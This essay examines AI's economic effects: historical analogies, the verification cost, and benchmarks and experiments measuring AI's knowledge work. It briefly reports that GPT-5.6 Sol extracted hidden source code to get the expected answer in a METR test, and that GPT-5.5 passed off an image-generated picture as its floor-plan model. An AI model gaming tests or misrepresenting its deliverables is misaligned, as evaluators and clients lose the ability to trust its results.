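ChatGPT was an invention built on an existing technology. OpenAI already offered its language models to programmers, and the chat window let people who don't program use them too. Baily and colleagues list many later examples. Microsoft and GitHub put assistants into office software and programming tools, and Google built NotebookLM, which turns a reader's documents into a spoken discussion. Nvidia sells software that connects AI models to robots and helps them track their position while mapping their surroundings. Developers have also built agents that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and others that edit and test code with little supervision.

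Patents are weaker evidence than they first appear, since this test concerns what people in other industries invent because AI exists, while the index of American AI patents counts inventions in AI itself. The index began climbing in 2018 and has stayed about 50% above its earlier level since 2019. Baily and colleagues connect the rise to the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. They note that patents in areas close to generative AI, such as language and vision, rose even more. However, the overall rise came three years before ChatGPT.

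Most of the examples are also software made by software companies. When factories electrified, the most important inventions were single-storey buildings and new ways of arranging work, and these came from the users of electricity. Baily and colleagues leave open whether firms will reorganise as much around generative AI. They cite Bresnahan's 2024 observation that earlier kinds of AI spread mainly in firms that needed little reorganisation, such as those that had been digital from the start. Similarly, the Taftville mill replaced its steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. AI clearly prompts new products, but there is much less evidence that it prompts new ways of running a hospital or a bank.

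### Is AI a method of invention?

A method of invention could matter more than a general-purpose technology because it affects how quickly all other technologies improve. Suppose new ideas add 1% a year to output per hour, and AI makes researchers 20% more productive. New ideas would then add 1.2% a year, at least at first. The extra 0.2 percentage points would equal the basic estimate of electricity's contribution in its best period, even if nobody outside research used AI. How long the gain lasted would depend on how quickly good ideas became harder to find.

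Baily and colleagues describe several ways generative AI could help researchers. It can fill gaps in imperfect observations, such as a blurred image of a distant galaxy, and analyse large collections of text. "Digital twins", computer models of a real object or patient, could replace some physical experiments. Generative AI can also draft literature reviews and grant applications, though Baily and colleagues are unsure whether this saves time once someone has checked the drafts.

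Researchers have started using AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics papers acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. In biology, 17% of new papers acknowledge language models, almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Some of the increase may be due to researchers becoming more willing to admit using AI. Using AI also doesn't necessarily make researchers more productive, so their results are better evidence of its effect.

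The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

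The Riemann Hypothesis proof's economic value is remote. Mathematicians had long been working out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, so the proof gives engineers no new formula to use. People also don't understand the proof yet. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. The proof also took months of work under expert guidance, so it is better evidence of what AI can add to a specialist's research than of what AI can do alone.

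**The Navier–Stokes problem.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether smooth solutions always exist or can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. Williams reports that OpenAI released a solution in September 2026, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's result as an example of AI directly speeding up research. Engineers designing aircraft and forecasters predicting the weather already use computers to solve the equations approximately, and those calculations work the same way whatever the answer to the mathematical question. Any economic benefit would have to come from new methods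 based on the proofs.

**Rentosertib**, a drug for lung scarring, is much closer to the market. Insilico Medicine found it with the help of AI and has completed a Phase 2a trial, a fairly small test in patients. Approval normally also requires a larger Phase 3 trial, and patients still have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it works. If discovery took four years out of twelve and AI halved that, the whole process would still take ten. Testing is a bottleneck task, a slow step that limits the total time however fast the other steps become.

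These results answer one of the doubts that Baily and colleagues raise when they note a debate over whether generative AI learns the underlying structure of a subject or only rules of thumb, which would limit its use in science. However the models work internally, they have now helped to settle questions that defeated the best human specialists. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof immediately and no one has to run an experiment. The case that AI is a method of invention is therefore strong in mathematics, while in medicine and engineering it is still mostly a forecast.

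### Is the category any use?

Some economic historians object to classifying technologies this way. In his 2008 paper *Does Economic History Need GPTs?*, Alexander Field doubted that the concept of a general-purpose technology helps to explain the past. Writers apply the label loosely, and usually to technologies they already know were important. A label given to a technology because it was important can't explain why it was important.

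Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies, including physical products such as the three-masted sailing ship, processes such as smelting ore, and ways of organising work such as mass production. They leave out refrigeration, although it spread across the economy, improved for a century and made supermarkets and frozen food possible. Their definition requires hindsight, since a technology must start with much scope for improvement and then "come to be" widely used. An economist in 1800 could have seen that steam engines had room to improve, but not that they would drive ships and power stations.

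Lipsey and colleagues ended their 2005 list of general-purpose technologies with nanotechnology, which they expected to become one during this century. Two decades later, it has produced useful materials but has had far less effect than computers. AI could disappoint in the same way, though it has already spread much further than nanotechnology had in 2005.

The reasoning behind the tests still holds despite the criticism, even if people disagree about which technologies belong on the list. A technology that gets cheaper every year, and that other people keep building on, can go on raising productivity after a one-off invention would have stopped. Researchers can also measure prices and new products while a technology is still young. The three tests are more useful for judging how far a technology meets each one than for deciding whether it qualifies. AI is improving exceptionally fast, its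 range of uses is wide but unevenly exploited, and the inventions it has prompted are still mostly in software and research.

### Why the tests don't settle the size

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, judge that AI appears to meet all three criteria. They think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, but find that the effect across the American economy has been small so far. These findings are compatible because the criteria cover how a technology develops, not how much of the economy's work it improves or by how much.

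Technologies that pass the tests can differ greatly in their economic effect. If two technologies each cut the cost of the tasks they reach by 30%, one that reaches tasks making up 5% of the economy's costs, spread across every industry, saves 1.5% of total costs, while one that reaches 40% saves 12%. Both could improve every year and inspire thousands of inventions, so both would pass. Steam and computers are on everybody's list of general-purpose technologies, yet computers at their peak added about four times as much to annual growth as steam did at its peak.

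A technology can pass the tests without raising growth above its recent rate. Baily and colleagues warn that the gains from older kinds of machine learning, and from information technology as a whole, may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to make up for those lost gains before growth could speed up. How much larger AI's effect could be than that of computers depends mostly on how much of the mental work people now do it can take over.

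## Could AI do for knowledge work what machines did for physical labour?

People who expect AI to transform mental work often argue from history:

1. Machines made physical work cheap.
2. Output per worker multiplied, and the people whose tasks machines took over moved into other jobs, eventually at higher pay.
3. AI is now making thinking cheap.
4. So output per knowledge worker will multiply too, and people will again move into other, better-paid jobs.

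The analogy is more than forty years old. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes a 1982 passage in which the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief wrote that machines were moving from replacing muscle to taking over "the functions of the human nervous system". He didn't expect workers to benefit, and thought human labour would stop being the main factor of production. People can therefore accept the analogy and still disagree completely about what happens to jobs and wages.

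Machines let manual workers produce far more. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2021) cite an 1886 US government report on musket making. One worker with hand tools could turn and fit one stock in a ten-hour day. Three workers using specialised machines, each for part of the job, could finish 125 to 150 in the same time, or 40 to 50 times as many per person. Bootmakers and shoemakers reported saving 80% of the labour.

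These machines replaced more than muscle, however. Bessen (2008) explains in *More Machines or Better Machines?* that a handloom weaver raised and lowered sets of threads, sent the shuttle across between them and pressed each new thread into place. The first power looms did all of this. Because weaving by hand took skill as well as strength, it is a better precedent for AI than pumping water or hauling coal.

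### Displacement and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the framework most economists now use for this question. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks machines can't do (the productivity effect). New tasks also appear in which people have an advantage over machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019).

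Suppose a law office employs 100 people who spend half their time drafting documents and half advising clients, and wages are its only cost. If AI does all the drafting for almost nothing, the office needs only 50 people for the same work, and competition halves its prices. The number of jobs then depends on how much more legal work clients buy at the lower price. If they buy twice as much, all 100 people keep their jobs. If they buy four times as much, the office needs 200 people, but if they buy only 40% more, it needs 70.

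Now suppose the AI costs nearly as much as the people it replaced, so prices fall by only 2.5%. The office still needs half as many people for the same work, but it attracts hardly any new clients. An AI that saves little money can therefore be worse for workers than one that saves a lot, because it displaces just as many of them and creates much less new demand.

New tasks have often helped in the past. Bessen (2015) points out in *Toil and Technology* that desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers but increased the number of graphic designers. But new tasks may not appear quickly enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The second premise of the analogy, that displaced workers move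 into other and better jobs, held over the long run but was already becoming less reliable before frontier AI existed.

### The factory weavers

The most encouraging historical case is weaving, which James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, has studied. During the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Late in the century, weavers' wages also rose sharply compared with those of other workers.

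This happened because people bought far more cloth once it became cheap. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) reports that labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose almost 30-fold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. These figures imply that the country needed roughly three times as much labour to make its cloth, even though each yard took far less work than before.

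The important quantity is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In Bessen's model, competition passes every productivity gain on to customers, so a 1% rise in output per worker cuts the price by about 1%. This gives a simple rule:

percentage change in employment = (price elasticity of demand − 1) × percentage change in output per worker

Better technology creates jobs in the industry if the elasticity of demand is above one and destroys them if it is below one. Bessen's rough estimates for three American industries show how far elasticity can fall.

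| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

A 1% productivity gain would have raised employment in cotton textiles by about 1.1% in 1810 and cut it by about 1% in 1995. When cloth was expensive, many people had few clothes, and a lower price let them buy more. Later they could afford curtains as well. Eventually most people had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts barely increased sales. The American industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

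The same rule suggests that AI will affect different kinds of knowledge work very differently. Many people can't afford a lawyer, a private tutor or custom software, so cheaper services could bring in many new customers. But a household needs only one tax return a year, however little it costs. Computers have had mixed effects too. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) found that greater computer use between 1984 and 2007 was associated with job losses in manufacturing but weak job growth in other industries.

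Bessen's argument depends on machines leaving some of the work to people. A power loom still needed someone to replace empty bobbins and mend broken threads, and as each weaver produced more cloth, those remaining tasks became more valuable. Partial automation like this has been normal. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen finds only one, lift operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. But he accepts that if AI replaces people completely in an occupation, higher demand for the service won't create jobs in it. In 2019, he limited his optimism to the following ten or twenty years and based it on AI that still failed badly at many tasks people do.

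### The handloom weavers

The weavers who gained were mostly different people from those whose work the power loom replaced. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) summarises research by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on British handloom weavers, who worked at home or in small workshops. Machines had made yarn cheap, so merchants wanted more weavers, and in 1806 handloom weavers earned about twice as much as workers in cotton factories. After the power loom arrived, their wages collapsed. By 1820 they earned 25% less than factory workers, and their real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling.

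A technology can help an occupation for years by automating the step next to it, then ruin it by automating its main task. Programmers who benefit when AI writes their documentation may be in the same position as weavers were when spinning machines made yarn cheap.

The harm to handloom weavers was slow to show up in employment figures. In 1820 Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers, and the number of weavers didn't fall until the 1830s. Hundreds of thousands of people kept weaving for very low pay. Some did so because they disliked the factories, where conditions were dangerous and workers had no control over their hours. For at least the first two decades of the century, the factories also grew too slowly to hire many weavers, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note that the power-loom workers who eventually replaced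 the weavers were fewer and earned less than skilled weavers once had.

Factory workers also waited a long time to benefit. Bessen attributes decades of flat factory wages to a lack of standard skills and training. A weaver who had learned one mill's machines could not easily take that skill to another, so mills had little reason to compete for her. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on workers' lack of power, since workers had no legal right to bargain collectively and little political voice.

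### Did wages lag behind output across the whole economy?

Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) examines the lag in British wages for workers in general, not only weavers. It compares output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

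Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. In Allen's model, new machinery made capital scarce and therefore very profitable. The rate of profit doubled, and labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth. Factory owners saved much of their profit and invested it in more equipment. Once there was enough equipment to match the new technology, wages began to rise with output. On this account, the delay in wage growth was part of how industrialisation worked, because high profits paid for the investment that eventually raised wages.

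In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) repeated the comparison with newer output data and found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9% and real wages by 11.6%. Wages fell further behind in the 1820s and 1830s, but by 1850 the gap was small again. Labour's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. The share going to profits also grew, while landowners' share fell.

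Part of the disagreement is about which prices to use. Workers' living standards depended on the prices of what they bought, much of which was food. But to calculate labour's share of income, you have to compare wages with the prices of everything the country produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper and which Britain exported in large amounts. Allen didn't have the data to make that comparison. The distinction could matter for AI too. If software and legal documents become very cheap while rent and food don't, a typical household's living standards will rise more slowly than output.

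Crafts has the better evidence on labour's share, and his figures make the Industrial Revolution a weak example of machines enriching owners at workers' expense. They also weaken the optimistic analogy, because real wages rose only 11.6% in 50 years. Crafts thinks even this was good for the time, since Britain's population was growing by 1.13% a year, which in earlier centuries would have cut real wages by about a quarter. The gains were small for everybody because productivity grew slowly. If AI raises productivity much faster, there will be more to share, but the British record can't show how it would be divided. The national average also hides the losses of the handloom weavers, which happened regardless of whether Allen or Crafts is right.

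### The comparison with horses

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, based his pessimism on a different precedent, comparing human workers with the horses that tractors replaced on farms. New technology had long seemed good for horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways had replaced the stagecoach, according to a passage by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Then engines became good enough to do horses' main jobs. The number of American horses fell from about 20 million in 1915 to 4.5 million in 1959, according to the magazine Commonweal.

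Sixty years of rising demand for horses were therefore no guide to what would happen when a machine could pull a plough. If the analogy holds, two centuries of rising demand for human labour are an equally poor guide to what would happen if machines could do most of what people do.

Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also uses horses to criticise output per worker, a common measure of progress. He imagines dividing a constant harvest by the number of animals or tractors used to produce it. As tractors took over, the harvest per horse would have risen quickly, and a statistician might have concluded that horses were becoming more productive. Output per worker can rise for the same reason, as machines do more of the work and people become less necessary.

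The usual reply is that people, unlike horses, can learn new jobs. A displaced weaver could become a spinner, a clerk or a railway guard. This explains why tractors and looms didn't make people unemployable. It is less convincing for AI, because people moved into jobs that machines couldn't yet do, and many of those jobs were mental work.

Another reply is based on comparative advantage, the theory that explains why people gain from trading even with someone who is better at everything. As long as computing power is limited, it makes sense to use it where it is most valuable and leave other tasks to people. But the theory doesn't guarantee that those tasks will pay enough to live on. Farmers could have kept using horses for light work, but the work wasn't worth the cost of feeding and stabling them. The main difference is that people can own shares in the machines and vote to tax them. Those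 are good reasons to think people won't share the horses' fate, although they protect people's incomes rather than their jobs.

### Why earlier computers stopped at routine work

Leontief expected computers to replace office workers, but for decades they replaced only some. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the standard explanation in 2003. A traditional computer program does only what a programmer has written down, so it can take over a task only if somebody can state the rules for doing it. The economists called such tasks routine. Calculating a payroll and tightening the same bolt all day are both routine in this sense. Their examples of non-routine work included medical diagnosis, legal writing and driving a truck.

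Leontief noticed part of this himself. Fabius Maximus (2015) quotes his claim that a machine could in principle replace anyone who works by "following specific instructions". But Leontief gave too little weight to how much skilled work has no such instructions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. An experienced editor, for example, can see that a paragraph is confusing without being able to list the rules that make it so.

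The theory fits what happened to jobs. *The Future of Work*, by Chuah, Loayza and Schmillen, describes how employment in the United States and other rich countries grew among the most and least skilled workers and shrank among factory and clerical workers in the middle. Computers took over the clerks' rules-based tasks and made analysts and managers more productive, but had little direct effect on cleaners.

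Modern AI learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. To build a traditional program that recognises an angry letter, a programmer would have to list the words and phrases that express anger, and would miss sarcasm. A machine-learning system starts with thousands of letters and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its answers match the examples. Developers train language models this way on almost everything people have written down, then train them further by rewarding good answers. This is why AI can now draft legal documents, a task Autor, Levy and Murnane had considered beyond computers.

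Automating a task no longer requires explicit rules, but it does require plenty of examples or a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones. Mathematics and programming offer both, while deciding whether to merge two companies offers neither, because every case is different and the result takes years to judge. Unlike a rule-based program, a system that learns from examples also has no written rules that people can read to find out when it will fail.

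### Can AI take the new tasks too?

Two features of AI could make it more disruptive than the power loom. The first is how cheaply it spreads a skill. A mill that wanted more cloth had to buy more looms and train more weavers, and Bessen found that a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time. When an AI developer teaches a model to review contracts, every copy can do it immediately, though the chips and electricity to run each copy still cost money.

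The other feature is generality. A power loom couldn't repair itself or keep the mill's accounts, so people did those jobs, at least until someone invented another machine. That delay gave workers time to benefit from new tasks. A general AI model may be able to attempt a new office task on the day it appears. For example, models can write instructions for each other, which once looked like a promising new task for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect depends on tasks in which people have an advantage, so it would be much weaker if AI could learn most new tasks as quickly as people.

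This would make AI's effect on output larger, and its effect on workers worse, than the analogy suggests. How close AI is to that point depends on how well it performs whole jobs, including the parts that involve judgement, trust and physical presence. A patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis even if AI made it, and a company may want a named person to sign its accounts.

### The cost of checking

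Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues that AI will have a smaller effect than computers because someone must check its work. Computers and the internet mostly made calculation faster and information easier to find. A search engine could return an irrelevant document, but it didn't make one up, and a spreadsheet with bad data in it still added correctly. AI produces the finished text or code, and it can be wrong in ways that look right. Frey calls the resulting cost a "verification tax":

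net time saved = time saved producing a draft − time spent making sure it can be trusted

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency court motion without catching citations that AI had invented, and the opposing lawyers found them first. Frey thinks the problem of checking AI's work is worst where mistakes are expensive and hard to see, as in law, medicine and engineering. Checking takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. AI agents add to the danger because they can mistakenly delete a database or move money before anyone reads their output. Partridge (2026) reported in *Carl Benedikt Frey* that Frey was still warning people in late November 2026 not to expect miracles from AI.

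AI can still save experts a lot of time even if they have to check its work. Suppose a report takes an expert ten hours to write. If instructing the AI takes one hour and checking the draft takes four, the expert can produce twice as many reports, even though most of the day goes to checking. If checking falls to one hour, output rises fivefold. AI saves time unless the expert has to redo the research from scratch.

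The history of weaving suggests that supervision can come to take much less labour. Early power looms also needed watching, because threads broke, shuttles flew out or jammed, and a slow weaver could let an error ruin the cloth. The power loom turned weavers from makers of cloth into supervisors of machines, much as Frey expects AI to do to lawyers. At first a skilled weaver could manage only two looms, but by 1902 an American weaver was running seven or eight. Bessen attributes much of the saving in labour to what weavers learned on the job rather than to the looms' original design.

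Comparing AI to industrial machinery makes AI look better than it should in one respect, because AI's mistakes can be harder to spot. A weaver can see a broken thread, but an invented citation looks just like a real one. The comparison works best where a computer can check the output, as with a mathematical proof written in Lean or code that comes with good tests. Software can also easily check whether a court case exists, but it can't easily judge whether a legal strategy is wise.

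Responsibility is separate from accuracy, but it doesn't always require a person to read everything. A bank is responsible for the interest its computers calculate, and it relies on tests and audits of the system because no employee could check every account. Frey himself expects that better audit trails and clearer standards could help people get more value from AI, though he thinks courts, insurers and professions will take much longer to develop them than companies take to release new models. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect a delay than a permanent limit.

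Frey also warns that firms may hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI can write the first drafts, and so end up with too few experienced people to check them. Better automatic checking would solve the firms' problem, but it would remove one of the main new tasks that AI has created for people.

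## How much real knowledge work can AI do?

Estimates of how much knowledge work AI can do vary widely, mainly because researchers measure different things. Some judge which tasks AI could speed up in principle. Others give AI an assignment and compare the result with a professional's, time people working with and without AI, or study what people already use it for. The estimates usually shrink as the measure gets closer to paid work, but scores on one of the most realistic tests have risen rapidly over the past year.

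### Exposure to AI

A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The best-known estimates come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The paper uses O*NET, a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needed for each task without lowering the quality. A chat window was enough for some tasks, but others would require additional software, such as a tool that lets the model search a company's files.

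"GPTs are GPTs", a 2023 paper, estimated that American workers could do about 15% of their tasks significantly faster, at the same quality, with a chat window alone. With additional software, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. Much of that software didn't exist in 2023, but agents can now search files, run code and operate other programs, so the higher range is now more relevant.

The raters judged tasks from short descriptions, without trying any of them. They also sorted tasks with a single cut-off. A report that takes 29 minutes with AI instead of an hour counts as exposed, just like one that AI writes unaided, but a report that takes 35 minutes doesn't count. Exposure is also measured as a share of tasks, so a task that takes ten minutes a week can count as much as one that fills every afternoon.

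Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a successor, *Labor market impacts of AI*, in March 2026. Their "observed exposure" counts tasks for which people already use Claude at work, and gives more weight to uses in which Claude does the task itself. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings put 94% of tasks within AI's reach, but Claude's use covered only 33%. This measure has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out work that people do with other companies' models and tasks that a new model could do but nobody has tried yet.

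### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests how well AI produces finished pieces of work. It covers 44 occupations that people do largely on computers, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, the supervisor of a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare the AI's version with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which they judge the AI's version better or call it a tie.

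Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval with two other tests of office and freelance work.

| Test | Work covered | Average human time | Judge | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | human experts | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | AI with a checklist | 30% |
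| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | human experts | 4% |

GDPval scores rose quickly. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, the best model when the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47%. Five months later, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

Much of the testing of newer models uses GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis. An AI judge compares the models' work and gives each model an Elo rating, like those of chess players. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 led in summer 2026 with a rating of 1,861. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Claude Opus 5.5 still beats the newer and more expensive Fable 5.2 on this test. The ratings rank the models but don't measure how often their work matches a professional's.

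A score of 74% also doesn't mean that AI could do 74% of the work in those occupations. GDPval gives the AI exactly what it needs for each task, whereas an employee often has to find the right information first and may discover halfway through that the request made no sense. The AI can't ask the client to clarify the request or revise its work after feedback.

APEX-Agents makes the AI search for the documents it needs among duplicates, abandoned drafts and files about other clients. The best score was much lower than on GDPval, even though the tasks take people less than a third as long. The messy files are only part of the reason, because APEX-Agents also includes tasks rewritten to make them harder for AI.

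Electricity reached ordinary shops and offices as well as the most profitable industries, and GDPval's broad selection of occupations is more useful for judging whether AI could do the same than a test limited to high-value fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because the most capable models will have their effect where work is valuable enough to justify their price. Its own test, which GPT-6.2 Astra leads, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. This is a sensible way to compare frontier models.

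### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, collected them from freelancers on the website Upwork. Typical projects include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing up a floor plan. The average price was $633 and the median was $200. Half the projects took the freelancer less than 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones raised the average to 29 hours.

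Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best system at the time | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

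*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure from Anthropic's launch comparison. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The original 2.5% is therefore badly out of date as evidence that AI can't do paid work.

Some of the rise came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models tested had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each piece of work before it was submitted. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so better models probably explain most of the rise since then.

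Cost matters as well as quality. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Fable 5's budget as $150 per project. If every project used the full budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate, which is more than the average freelancer charged. At 41.3%, it would cost about $363, which is less than the average project cost but more than the median. The client would also have to work out which results were acceptable.

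The results are hard to judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about the overall success rate of older models. On two newer models, the AI judge passed two to three times as many projects as the human judges did. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge would notice only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and AI agents are still fairly weak at operating such software.

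The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out projects that involve talking to clients, such as tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. It is also weighted towards work that judges can see or hear, so it poorly represents what lawyers, accountants and managers do. Text is generally easier for AI than 3D design, so the index may understate what AI can do in a law office. But it may also overstate AI's usefulness there, because it excludes work that involves talking to clients.

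### How long a task can AI finish?

The research nonprofit METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the AI on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. By this curve, a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert eight hours, though the model might finish it in twenty minutes.

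A 50% chance of success isn't good enough for most work, so METR also publishes the horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter. In May 2026 it was 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey of experts, the best figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the preview nearly reached that before the survey closed.

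The measure has become less precise as models have improved. In June, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. That estimate counts cheating as failure, as METR normally does. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes would have raised the horizon to over 270 hours, which the technology site eWEEK (2026) notes is beyond the test's reliable range. The lower figure is the better guide to useful work, since an employer gains nothing from a program that passes the test but doesn't work.

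The test also has few long tasks. When METR (2026) revised it in January, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more more than doubled, but only to 31. A few unusual results can therefore change the estimate a lot.

Time horizons don't seem to predict what AI can do outside software and similar fields. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The Center for AI Safety gives music transcription as an example of work that a skilled person does quickly but AI still can't do, while AI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. So a model with an 11-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day and a half of work in any office job.

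### Experiments with workers

Tests of AI working alone don't measure how much it helps people. *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, was the first large study of this in a real workplace. It began circulating in 2023. A software company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Staff got it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Among 5,172 workers, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved most. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The economists think the assistant had learned the best workers' habits from old chats and passed them on to the others.

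Customer support suits AI well because the same problems recur and the company has thousands of past examples. In early 2025, METR tested AI in a much harder setting. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

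The programmers knew their projects so well that AI could add little to what they knew, and they spent time checking and correcting AI-generated code that didn't meet the projects' standards. The study covered few people and used models that are now very old. Its most lasting result may be that the programmers badly misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

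METR tried again with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers had stopped submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment chose at random which tasks had to be done without AI, so it would miss the largest gains if programmers held back the tasks where AI helps most.

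A much larger experiment covered ordinary office work. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe, Nicole Immorlica and Christopher Stanton followed 7,137 workers at 66 companies, some of whom received an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of work people did. Workers can get through email faster on their own, but they need other people's agreement to cut the department's meetings.

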